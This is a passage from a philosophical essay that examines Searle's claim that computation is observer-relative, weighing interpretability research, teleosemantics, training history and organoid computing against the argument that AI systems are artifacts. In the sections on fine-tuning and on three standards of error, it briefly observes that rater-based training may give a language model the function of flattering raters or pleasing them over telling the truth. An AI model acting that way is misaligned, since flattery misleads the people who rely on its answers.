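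The hundreds of gate readings for each circuit are more of a problem. A neuron that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count everything above 0 as a 1, and AND if we count only 2 as a 1. Later neurons can rule out some of these readings, but evidently many survive. The neuron resembles the gate with three voltage ranges, and the robust mapping account would reject both readings here too. Méloux and colleagues' criteria are therefore looser than the ones philosophers have proposed. Nobody has shown that stricter criteria would leave only one reading, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not.

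A network could still have a definite structure even if several explanations of it survive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats such results as being about which structure we can recover from the evidence, not about which entities exist. Whatever all those explanations have in common is still a fact about the network.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more sweeping result. If the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The theorem has further assumptions, which Sutter and colleagues consider realistic:

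- the possible inputs are finite in number or can at least be listed;
- every input produces a different state in each layer, so the network never loses information about its input;
- in each layer, some state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order.

The second assumption plays the same role as Putnam's assumption that a rock is never in the same state twice. If every input produces a different state in a layer, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from that state and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the mapping can select a state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The swap then succeeds, but only because the mapping contains the computation that researchers hoped to find in the network.

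Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones ever learn the task, but with flexible mappings, the algorithm fitted models of every size. It even fitted models perfectly before training, when their weights were still random.

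An untrained model cannot complete the sentence, so it is hard to believe that it runs an algorithm for doing so. Two further results suggest how to tell a found algorithm from an assigned one. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the axes, the fit rose during training roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's performance. When they trained a flexible mapping on some names and tested it on others, it failed. They still see a dilemma, because linear mappings may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, but there is no accepted principle for limiting the complexity of other mappings.

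*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group and others, describes how linear mappings can also produce false discoveries. Suppose one direction in a network's activity distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear mapping can join the two, so that swapping a masculine subject for a feminine one changes "is" to "are". The network then appears to make verbs agree with gender, although it does not. The researchers produced this effect in a real language model.

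The researchers found a more plausible false match in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A rotation could not locate the carry, but a slightly more flexible mapping seemed to. When the researchers deleted the part of the activity that the mapping had picked out, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model was apparently not using it to add. Other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion, but a plot of the activity also suggested that the mapping was wrong. The direction that showed whether a sum needed a carry was at right angles to the direction that shifted the answer by ten. The corresponding directions lined up in a genuine case, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects.

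Parasite features show that passing the swap test does not establish that a network uses a particular algorithm. They also count against the idea that the algorithm is whatever researchers assign. If it were, a mapping that passed the test could not be mistaken. Here the mapping passed, but other experiments on the same network gave good reason to reject it.

### Geiger, Harding and Icard's defence

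Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, who helped to develop causal abstraction, accept the theorem about unrestricted mappings. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), they define implementation relative to a class of permitted mappings. A system implements an algorithm if, after one redescribes the system with a permitted mapping and ignores some details, every intervention on the algorithm matches one on the system. If all mappings are permitted, they are willing to say that a network implements every suitable algorithm. They count this as a minimal but genuine sense of implementation, because people can use each mapping to manipulate the network so that it behaves as the corresponding algorithm would.

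Geiger and colleagues deny that every such implementation explains anything. In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no if only one pair matches. One hypothesis is that the child judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. If so, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also manage a new version of the task with arrows. An elaborate mapping that fits only the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. They argue that the algorithm must correspond to "vehicles native to how the system works" if it is to predict new cases.

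A recent finding about Llama 3.1 meets this standard. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Someone who had identified those neurons from sums alone could have used them to predict how the model would handle calendar questions. The carry that turned out to be a parasite came from the same model, so the difference between the two cases does not come from comparing a toy network with a real one.

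Geiger and colleagues concede that good explanations depend on the interests of the people who want them, and that the right limits on mappings may differ between brains and machines and from task to task. This could help Searle, because if interests determine the limits, and the limits determine which algorithm a network runs, then the algorithm seems to depend on an interpreter after all.

Interests determine less than this suggests, however. A researcher may or may not care about predicting what a network will do with unfamiliar names, but the network determines which mappings predict this correctly and what happens when someone deletes the neurons that a mapping picks out.

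The preference for linear mappings has some basis in how networks are built. Each layer of a typical network starts from weighted sums of its inputs, so information that lies along a straight direction is immediately available to the next layer. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable first guess, but they do not always work. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that store sequences in a form no linear mapping can separate.

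Researchers may not always need to propose the algorithm first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing procedure can recover a causal abstraction from a system's low-level variables, provided that many of those variables have similar roles. Somebody still has to judge whether a given network meets that condition, but Ma and Kanai describe this kind of judgement as testable by experiment.

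### What is left for Searle

The unrestricted theorem improves on Searle's wall because its mappings give the right results for inputs that did not occur. But it fails to support premise 2 for much the same reason the wall did. The mappings it needs are so permissive that one can use them to find the algorithm in networks that cannot do the task, and there are ways to exclude these mappings without appealing to anyone's decision about what the network computes.

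These experiments are a bigger problem for Preston's version of the thesis than for Searle's, because Preston's requires someone to have already assigned the digits. In the modular addition network, engineers assigned numbers to the inputs and outputs, but nobody assigned angles to anything inside. Deleting the five frequencies would have ruined the network's arithmetic even before anyone had noticed them, which counts against a reply Preston could make, that Nanda and colleagues assigned the angles when they interpreted the network.

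Searle could accept every result and still say that the rotations in a network are not a computation until someone interprets them as one, just as he said of the text editor's pattern in his brain. No experiment of this kind could refute him. But researchers do not need to mention "computation" in this sense when they predict what a network will do.

Kripke's problem is harder to put aside. Llama 3.1 gets 0.9% of two-digit sums wrong. One could say that it runs an algorithm for addition and sometimes slips, or that it perfectly runs a more complicated algorithm with those answers built in. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their definition favours the complicated algorithm. They suggest that the simpler one may still explain more, because it predicts better or because a larger system treats the departures as errors and tends to correct them. Better prediction is a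 good reason to describe the model as adding, but it does not make the wrong answers mistakes, just as a planet makes no mistake when it strays from a simple orbit. Correction is more promising, since training adjusts a network whenever its answers depart from a target, although the people who run the training choose the target.

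## Can training give a network a function of its own?

Searle's argument is about what physical states are, so it does not depend on how a machine came to be in its present state. If an engineer typed a set of weights into one chip and a training run produced the same weights in an identical chip, Searle would say that no voltage in either chip is a 1 until someone interprets it that way.

The argument is open to an objection because it ignores history. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. If being for adding depends on history in the same way, then looking only at a chip's present state is the wrong way to find out whether it is for adding. Ma and Kanai distinguish a system's dependence on causal relations with its surroundings from dependence on an interpreter's stipulation, and see only dependence on stipulation as a threat to objectivity. The same distinction applies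 to causal relations with the past, so a function could depend on history without depending on an interpreter.

### What a state is for

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, what a state represents depends on what the state is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that proponents usually take a state to be for whatever natural selection or some similar process selected it for. Ruth Millikan's version relies mainly on natural selection. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and the frog strikes with its tongue. Frogs whose cells responded to flies ate better and left more offspring, so on this view the cells are for detecting flies. If they fire at a drifting speck of dirt, that is an error, whatever any observer thinks.

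Fred Dretske gave learning a similar role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

1. A state of the bird's visual system is correlated with red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

The bird then uses the state as a sign of pellets, so the state can be wrong, for example when the bird sees a red bead.

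Butlin argues that trained networks can meet these conditions too. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity in the network is correlated with pictures of pandas and causes the answer "panda". Because of that correlation, training preserved the weights that connect the pattern to the answer. Dretske, however, wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial is. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in a book five years earlier.

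Searle would reject all of this, because he came to think that functions are observer-relative too. On his view, nature contains causes and effects, and people who value survival call some of the effects functions. A selection theorist can answer that "function" is shorthand for a historical fact. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that is true whatever anyone values. But not every process that keeps some things and removes others creates a standard of success. Waves carry light pebbles off a beach and leave heavy ones, yet a light pebble that stays behind has not failed at anything. Anyone who claims that training gives a network a function of its own has to show that training is more like the evolution of hearts than the sorting of pebbles.

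### Language models and the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply teleosemantics to language models. A model handles words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and it learns from text alone. The vector grounding problem is whether these vectors are ever about dogs or uranium, or only about patterns in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it through some causal connection and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

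The causal connection is indirect, because it goes through the people who wrote the text. Most people's connection with enriched uranium is also indirect, since they know about it only from what others have told them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning as the source of selection. This is the further training that turns a predictor of text into a chatbot. Developers often have people rate a model's answers for qualities such as accuracy, then adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. An internal state that helps the model give true answers tends to survive this process, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them improves its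 predictions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the resulting meaning "intrinsic" in the sense that it does not depend on an interpreter, though it does depend on the model's history. In their preprint *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, later revised), they describe a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers, but they hold that none of its states would be about anything, because nothing in its past makes some answers successes and others failures. If a model reached the same weights by predicting text alone, its states would have only whatever functions prediction can give them.

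The Swamp LLM shows that, on this theory, much still depends on the physical facts about a network. Its weights would pass every test that interpretability researchers apply to the trained model's weights, so if those tests identify an algorithm, both models run it. History could at most add a fact about what the model should do. This fits Tucker's proposal that a system's structure determines what it computes, while something outside the system determines what it ought to compute.

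The philosopher Grindrod thinks it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has meaning, since models are already impressive without it. In their preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since a simple animal can have meaningful states and a complicated machine can lack them. The reply is fair, but it makes their case depend on what fine-tuning selects for.

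Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that training selects for the wrong thing. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to find food and escape predators, whereas developers select language models for adequate use of language. On this view, a model gets its connection with the world from its human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about uranium does not fully answer this, because it concerns how information reaches the model, not what the selection rewards. A frog that swallows dirt gets no nourishment even if the dirt looks exactly like a fly, but a model that gives a false answer gets full marks if the rater believes it. The model's training history therefore supports "pleases raters" as a description of its function at least as well as "tells the truth", although the two agree whenever the raters know the facts.

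### A network that has never seen 57

The rule that adjusts the weights shows more exactly what training can select for. In its simplest form, for each weight *w*, it is:

```
new w  =  w  −  η × (slope of L with respect to w)

L  =  average of (output − t)² over the training examples
```

Language models use a different measure of error and more elaborate versions of the rule, but the same choices arise.

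| Term | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| The layout that turns inputs and weights into an output | Engineers |
| The starting values of the weights | Usually a random number generator, within a range that engineers set |
| The inputs | Engineers select them, though other people may have written them |
| The target *t* | Engineers, or for a language model the writer of the next word |
| The measure of error *L* | Engineers |
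| The step size η | Engineers |
| The slopes and the final weights | Nobody, since they follow from the rest |

In fine-tuning, raters' judgements take the place of the written target.

Now suppose that engineers train a network only on sums of numbers below 57. There are 3,249 such pairs, counting from 0 + 0 to 56 + 56, and the engineers use them all. Kripke's quus function gives the ordinary sum for every one of them, but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. A small network can compute either function, depending on its weights:

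```
output  =  max(0, a·x + b·y + u·D)  +  v·D
```

Here *D* is a fixed part of the network that is 0 when both inputs are below 57 and 1 otherwise. Training can adjust the weights *a*, *b*, *u* and *v*. If *a* and *b* are 1 and *u* and *v* are 0, the network adds. If *a* and *b* are 1, *u* is −2,000 and *v* is 5, it computes quus for all inputs below 1,000. Given 68 and 57, for example, it subtracts 2,000 from 125, replaces the negative result with 0 and adds 5.

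Both sets of weights have zero loss on all 3,249 pairs. The rule moves *a* and *b* towards 1 but never adjusts *u* or *v*, because the slopes for *u* and *v* contain a factor of *D*, which is 0 in every training example. So *u* and *v* keep their starting values. If those were −3 and 2, the network will answer 124 for 68 and 57, which fits neither addition nor quus.

Engineers can change this by adding a term that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The weights *u* and *v* would then fade towards 0, and the network would very nearly add. Training would have favoured addition over quus, but only because the engineers added a preference for small weights, which is not a preference for addition. In a network with a different layout, small weights might favour a different function.

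One could also enter 68 and 57 and see what the network does. If it answers 124, that is a fact about the network, and someone who knew the weights could have predicted it. But it might be a network for addition that is slightly wrong, a network for quus that is badly wrong, or a network that correctly computes a function nobody has named. Kripke's point about malfunction applies here as it did to calculators, because the network's behaviour beyond 57 shows what it does with those numbers but not what it should do.

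Training history does not settle this either. Training kept the values of *a* and *b* because they gave the right sums for numbers below 57, but those were also the right answers for quus. The preprint calls it misguided to worry, as philosophers traditionally have, about whether meaning is determinate, on the grounds that theories of representation are scientific explanations. That attitude is reasonable when explaining why a frog's tongue strikes, but it does not show that a history of small sums makes 5 a wrong answer for 68 and 57.

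A selection theorist can still make the more modest claim that there might be a fact about what the network should do below 57, even if there is none about what it should do beyond that. If a fault later makes the network answer 12 when given 5 and 6, it has departed from what training kept its weights for, on either reading.

### Three standards of error

So far, judging a network by its designers' intention, its training objective or the history of its weights has led to much the same conclusions, but the conclusions can differ. Suppose raters reward a chatbot for confident answers, and it confidently states something false. The statement is an error judged by what the designers intended, but it may be a success judged by the training objective, which rewards high ratings.

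The objective and the history can also imply different functions. If an engineer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the training rule, each step increases the loss. The resulting network does very badly by both the objective and the designers' intention. But its weights have their values because those values moved its answers away from the targets, so if this kind of history gives functions, the network's function is to get sums wrong.

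| Standard | Is 5 wrong for 68 and 57? | Is the standard observer-relative? | Whose end is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | Yes, if they meant addition | Yes | The makers' |
| The training objective | It gives no verdict, because there is no target | Yes, though the amount of loss is not, once someone fixes the measure | The makers' |
| The history by which training kept the weights | It gives no verdict | No, if selection theories are right | Disputed |

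**The designers' intention.** This standard is observer-relative because a network has a purpose only relative to people who want to use it for something. There is still a fact about what those people intended, but they had no intentions about the network's internal parts, which nobody designed. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, reports Hurshman's argument that these parts therefore have no functions derived from intentions. It replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but forming them was the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals helped the concrete do its job. Similarly, the function of a part of a network is whatever it does to help the system do what people design, deploy or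 use it to do.

The abstract recommends these "deployment functions" over functions based on training history. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it learned only to predict text, and researchers who look inside it usually want to know why it succeeds or fails at its present job. This is a good reason for engineers to use deployment functions, but it does not show that training history gives no functions, since a part of the network might have both kinds. Deployment functions also don't help an opponent of premise 2, because they depend on what people want from the machine.

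Once the engineers have fixed the data, the targets and the measure of error, the size of a network's training loss no longer depends on anyone's opinion. But a high loss is not a mistake just because training lowers the loss. Water loses energy as it runs downhill, and water that stops in a pond halfway down has not made a mistake. The loss counts as error because the engineers want it to be low, and training would have raised it just as reliably if they had added the gradient instead of subtracting it.

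The engineers might object that their program generates each target with the instruction "*t* = *x* + *y*", so the objective covers 68 and 57. But Kripke would also ask what makes that program a program for addition, and the obvious answer is that the engineers meant addition. The objective therefore relies on their intention wherever it goes beyond the examples.

**The history of the weights** is the only one of the three that might defeat premise 2, because it doesn't depend on what anyone now thinks of the network. People contributed to that history by writing targets and rating answers, but their role was causal. Training kept certain weights because of what those weights did, and this remains true even if nobody goes on interpreting the network.

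Training can also produce functions that no maker wanted, such as flattering raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it may leave models with partly "alien" contents, which do not match human concepts. An unwanted function is hard to describe as the makers' end, but that does not make it the network's own. It might be nobody's end, like the rain that the water cycle produces.

### An end from outside

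An Aristotelian can reply that training changes nothing important, since an objective that engineers set is still an end imposed from outside. Tabaczek gives roughly this answer when he traces an AI's new dispositions back to ends that engineers introduced. Wolfgang Stegemann makes a related objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, where he argues that meaning enters the system from the people who produce the text, set the targets and interpret the outputs.

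Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, compares a language model with a PID controller, a common device that can hold an oven at a set temperature by responding to how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Technicians tune the controller until it works well, and Kryszak asks why it should matter that engineers tune a language model with less idea of what they are doing, since people judge success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's settings have functions too, since they do not think meaning requires understanding. But if even an oven controller gets a function from its history, having such a function does little to make a network resemble a living thing.

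The counter-reply is that a function's origin need not decide whose it is now. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between a state that depends on people to *acquire* its meaning and one that depends on people to *have* it, and the same distinction applies to ends. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, notes that gradient descent optimised the language model, a human optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the human. If every end supplied from outside remains borrowed, human ends look borrowed too.

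On Aquinas's view, God gives a tree its ends, and they are still the tree's own. So an end can come from a mind and belong to the thing that has it. An Aristotelian who wants to distinguish training from evolution therefore can't rely on the fact that a mind chose the target only in training. The distinction has to rest on what a network now is, as Feser's treatment of dogs and replicants also requires.

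An account of function could leave out history. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes replacing historical functions with another kind, and Piccinini's account does not need history either. Leaving it out would remove the objection from origins, but it wouldn't give the network a goal of its own, since on Piccinini's account a network serves its users' goals.

Success doesn't seem to benefit the network. A frog that catches flies lives longer, and the pellets feed the bird. When a network's loss falls, only its weights change. A network with a high loss runs just as well on the same chip. Engineers may delete it, but they may also delete a good network when they have a better one.

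Butlin offers the best case for saying that some networks nevertheless have goals. AlexNet learns the correct label for one picture at a time, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system's action changes the situation it faces next, and it receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer. One such system learned to play Atari video games, with the score as its reward. It keeps an estimate *Q* of how much reward will eventually follow each action, and corrects the estimate in the direction of:

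```
R  +  γ × (Q of the best next action)  −  (Q of the action just taken)
```

*R* is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an action earns no points, its current estimate is 2, and it leads to a position where the best action has an estimate of 10. With γ at 0.9, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate goes up. The system comes to choose the action because of what it makes possible later. Butlin argues that this makes the system a minimal agent with a goal, whereas AlexNet has only a function.

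This goal does not depend on an interpreter, since the system would act to raise its score even if nobody watched. But engineers chose the reward, and they could replace the score with its negative. The same network would then learn to lose without being any worse off, whereas a bird whose brain rewarded it for refusing food would starve. People also pursue goals that do them no good, so this difference does not prove that the network has no goal. For an Aristotelian, however, a thing's own end is not just an outcome it reliably pursues but one that belongs to its nature, as taking in water belongs to a vine's. Nothing in the training rule gives the network a nature that winning or losing could serve.

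## Does observer-relativity make a thing an artifact?

Even if Searle is right that a trained network computes nothing until someone interprets it (premise 2), concluding that the network is an artifact still requires premise 3, the claim that a thing is an artifact if it is the kind of thing it is only because of minds outside it. Gaine's reply to Feser already raised one difficulty for this premise, since on Aquinas's view a tree depends on God's mind. Premise 3 also has more ordinary counterexamples.

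### Four combinations

If premise 3 were true, nothing could be the kind of thing it is relative to observers without being an artifact. But being observer-relative and being an artifact seem to be independent of each other:

| | Artifact | Not an artifact |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer-relative** | A pocket calculator, as an adder | Orion, as a constellation |
| **Not observer-relative** | A carburettor, as a mixer of fuel and air | A person, as someone doing sums |

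Each entry includes a description because one object can have features of both sorts. A calculator's weight, for example, does not depend on anyone.

The stars of Orion are at very different distances from Earth, and they form a constellation only because people see a hunter in them. Nobody put the stars there, though. People did invent the hunter, but that makes only the hunter an artifact. The same reasoning about a chip would show only that people had invented an interpretation of it, whereas the argument about AI has to show that the machine itself is an artifact.

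In 1990, Searle used the carburettor as an example of something defined by its physical effects, since it would mix fuel with air even if nobody wanted the mixture. He made a similar point about artificial hearts in a 2014 article, which the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length. An artificial heart has to pump blood, whereas a computer model of a heart does not. Carburettors and artificial hearts are still artifacts, so refuting premise 2 would not show that AI systems aren't artifacts.

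The person doing sums at least fits premise 3, since a person is a natural substance and Searle, in the 2014 article, calls this kind of computation "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real".

### Neurons that read Braille

Computers with living parts are harder to classify. In August 2026, the medical school NUS Medicine (2026) unveiled a rack of 20 computers in Singapore that process information with living neurons grown from stem cells. Cortical Labs, the Australian company that makes them, grows the neurons directly on its chips and calls the model a "code deployable biological computer". According to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026), pumps, filters, gas mixing and temperature control keep the cells alive for up to six months. The announcement gave no benchmark.

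Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, describe this kind of computing in more detail. They worked with organoids, which here are balls of human brain tissue about half a millimetre across, each on eight electrodes. The procedure was:

1. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across a raised Braille letter.
2. A program converted the sensor's signals into a pattern of electrical pulses for the electrodes.
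3. The tissue responded, and the researchers counted the spikes of activity at each electrode over half a second, which gave them eight numbers.
4. An ordinary machine-learning classifier, which they had trained on such numbers, named the letter.

The system identified the right letter 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three. Random guessing among 26 letters would be right about 4% of the time.

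It is a physical fact that the tissue responds differently to different patterns. But a particular response counts as a "B" only because the researchers trained a classifier on labels they chose, so Searle could say that the organoid reads Braille only relative to them. He could make the same argument about living logic gates. Liu and colleagues mention cultured neurons that work as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 would make it a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0.

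The researchers were in Bristol and used the organoids over the internet, through a company's platform. When they logged off, the tissue no longer classified letters for anybody, and another team could have logged on and used it for something else. It would be strange if an organoid became an artifact, or stopped being one, each time someone logged on or off. The interpretation of a thing can change without changing whether it is an artifact.

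Whether an organoid is an artifact is a separate question. It closely resembles Feser's hammock of living vines, since its neurons go on living as neurons but stay on their electrodes only because people feed and house them. Feser would presumably call the cells natural but the apparatus an artifact, because people arrange and maintain it, which they were doing before anyone decoded a letter.

Some people would reject the choice between natural thing and artifact. The study *Public perceptions and expectations* describes organoids as hybrids of the two. When its participants chose from 13 descriptions, 33 picked "research tools" and 19 picked "living organisms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argues from domesticated plants that no sharp line separates natural things from artifacts. Seedless grapes serve growers' purposes, and they also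 help the vine reproduce, because people who like the fruit plant more vines. But even if being an artifact is a matter of degree, the degree to which an organoid is an artifact depends on how people grew and arranged it, not on how they interpret its spikes.

### Brains, hearts and weeds

Premise 3 may also prove too much. Searle held that a brain's supposed computations are as observer-relative as a calculator's, so if observer-relativity made things artifacts, brains would be artifacts too.

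A defender can answer that premise 1 isn't true of brains. A brain is a brain because of its tissue and its place in a living body, whatever computation people find in it, whereas an AI system is an AI system because of its computation.

This answer does not work as well for the heart. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) extended his thesis from computation to every function. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood and that pumping helps keep the animal alive. But Searle thinks that people who call pumping the heart's *function* are also judging the heart by its contribution to survival, which they value. On his view, if they thought the most important thing was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

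Searle also responds to philosophers who define functions without mentioning values. Larry Wright says Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Searle objects that colds spread germs and would not exist if they didn't, yet nobody thinks this is what colds are for. Ruth Millikan bases functions on a history of reproduction. Searle argues that his heart would have the function of pumping blood even if Darwin's account of its history were false.

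The example of colds is a good objection to Wright's wording, though a selection theorist could say that the virus, not the cold, has functions. The point about Darwin is weaker, because people could talk about water before they knew any chemistry, and may likewise have talked about functions before anyone knew what functions were. Millikan also says that she is introducing a technical term, not analysing the ordinary word, and Searle has no objection to that.

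If Searle is right about functions, premise 3 would absurdly make every heart an artifact. Hearts are plausibly hearts because they are for pumping blood, which is why people call a plastic pump an artificial heart. On Searle's view, something is for pumping only relative to people's values. An Aristotelian can avoid this conclusion by holding that the heart's purpose belongs to the animal. But in 1990, Searle supported premise 2 by saying that a physical state is computational only relative to an assigned role, function or interpretation. Someone who believes that organs have functions nobody assigned can't simply use that reason.

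Searle does not infer that hearts are artifacts. He separates "agentive" functions, the uses people make of things, from "nonagentive" ones such as the heart's. Even a thing with an agentive function need not be an artifact, since a stone can serve as a paperweight. Elsewhere he distinguishes objects people find from objects they build to serve a function, and he lists computers with chairs and bathtubs among those they build. His reason for calling computers artifacts is therefore that people build them.

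The simplest counterexample may be a dandelion, which is a weed only because gardeners don't want it. One could fairly object that "weed" is not the kind of thing a dandelion really is, but this objection shows that "kind" is ambiguous in the argument. If a thing's kind can be any description that fits it, premise 3 is false, because weeds and constellations are not artifacts. If its kind is what it most basically is, premise 1 is doubtful, because an Aristotelian will say that a chip is most basically silicon and metal. Even Tarzan's hammock would not satisfy premise 3 in this stricter sense, since on Feser's account it is most basically vines.

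### Interpreters and makers

Premise 3 is appealing largely because the phrase "through minds outside it" covers both a maker and an interpreter. Searle deliberately groups the two together. When he says that something is a screwdriver only relative to "observers and users", he includes makers, designers, owners, buyers and sellers. *Screwdriver Philosophy* notes that he also treats technical, biological and social functions alike. This broad grouping suits his purpose of explaining how money and screwdrivers can exist in a world of particles, but it is too broad for deciding what is an artifact.

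Searle claims that being an artifact is observer-relative. In *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, Seumas Miller objects that this claim seems "either false or trivial". On one reading of the objection, the claim is trivial if "observers" includes makers, because everyone agrees that artifacts have makers, and false if "observers" means people who only look at a thing and interpret it, because a screwdriver at the bottom of the sea is still an artifact.

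Some philosophers define artifacts by how people produce them and others by what they are for, and *Produced to Use* tries to combine the two ideas. Under either definition, interpreting a thing is not enough to make it an artifact. Risto Hilpinen, in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that an object is an artifact if and only if it has an author. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, argues that something belongs to an artifact kind, such as chairs, only if somebody meant to make a thing of that kind and succeeded.

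This dependence is historical, because the maker needs the intention only at or before the time of making, and the chair can outlast the carpenter. It is also constitutive, because the intention is part of what it is to be a chair, not only one of its causes. Someone who plants an acorn on purpose helps to cause an oak, but the intention isn't part of what it is to be an oak.

Interpreting a machine's processes can involve much less than making the machine. In the 2014 article, Searle says that a machine's processes are computations relative to "some actual or possible consciousness" that can interpret them. A merely possible interpreter has never done anything, so it cannot have made the machine.

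Even an actual interpreter does not make a thing an artifact just by interpreting it. Juvshik thinks a person can make a piece of driftwood into a wine rack without carving it, by taking it home and using it as one, but not just by looking at it on the beach and thinking "wine rack". The standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is stricter because it also requires some modification of the material. Hilpinen calls a natural object that people use without modifying it a "naturefact".

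One might therefore weaken premise 3 to cover only things that compute because people *use* them as computers. Pylyshyn's pigeons, trained to peck as a Turing machine, are a problem for this version. The flock would compute only because people used it that way, and perhaps the flock, as a machine, would be an artifact. But the pigeons would still be birds, because using something as a computer does not remove any nature it already had.

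Juvshik's account also covers trained networks reasonably well, without any theory of computation. Nobody in an automated frozen yogurt factory forms an intention about each tub, but its designers meant it to make frozen yogurt, and Juvshik counts this as an indirect intention. Engineers who set up a training run intend to get a chatbot in much the same way, even if they don't know which algorithm it will use. In a footnote, Juvshik considers a learning program that teaches itself to make yogurt, and suggests that its programmer may be relying on a chancy process, as inventors do when they experiment.

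An AI's unplanned abilities have a parallel in the history of the Post-it note. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong adhesive and got a weak one. About ten years later, Art Fry had the idea of putting it on the back of paper. Juvshik argues that Post-it adhesive came into existence with Fry's intention, not Silver's. If engineers trained a network to predict text and somebody later found that it could translate, then on this view the network would become an artifact of the kind *translator* when people adopted it as one.

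Someone could still argue that training a network is more like planting an acorn than running a factory. Juvshik's distinction between causing a thing and constituting it clarifies this disagreement but doesn't settle it, because we would first have to know whether a network, like an oak, has a nature that doesn't depend on the intentions of whoever started it.

### A better version of the argument

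The pigeons suggest a repair. Instead of inferring "artifact" from "observer-relative", a defender can ask whether anything with a nature of its own is left once we set the interpretation aside:

1. An AI consists of hardware and the computation that people find in it.
2. The hardware is an artifact, because people arranged its materials for an end that the materials do not have.
3. The computation belongs to the hardware only relative to an interpreter.
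4. Nothing else in the AI could have a nature of its own.

Therefore the AI is an artifact, with no nature beyond those of its materials.

A computer, *as* a computer, is an artifact, and nothing beyond the hardware and the interpretation could be a natural substance. Searle came close to this in 1990 when he wrote of commercial computers that "Without the homunculus there is no computation, just an electronic circuit." The homunculus here is the machine's user.

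This version handles the earlier counterexamples. If we set aside the interpretation, the brain is still a living organ and the trained flock is still a group of pigeons. The argument does not apply to Orion, because nobody arranged the stars. This version also gives Searle's thesis a clear purpose, which is to answer someone who grants that silicon chips are artifacts but thinks that the right program brings a new natural being into existence inside them. If the program exists only relative to an interpreter, it cannot do that.

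Step 4 is the most doubtful. A machine also has an organisation, the pattern of which voltages cause which, and this is neither a raw material nor an interpretation. In the network that added modulo 113, the five frequencies were affecting its output before anyone noticed them. A defender can count the organisation as part of the hardware, just as the knots are part of the hammock. But we need Feser's test of irreducible powers, rather than Searle's thesis, to determine whether the organisation is only an arrangement or amounts to a new substantial form.

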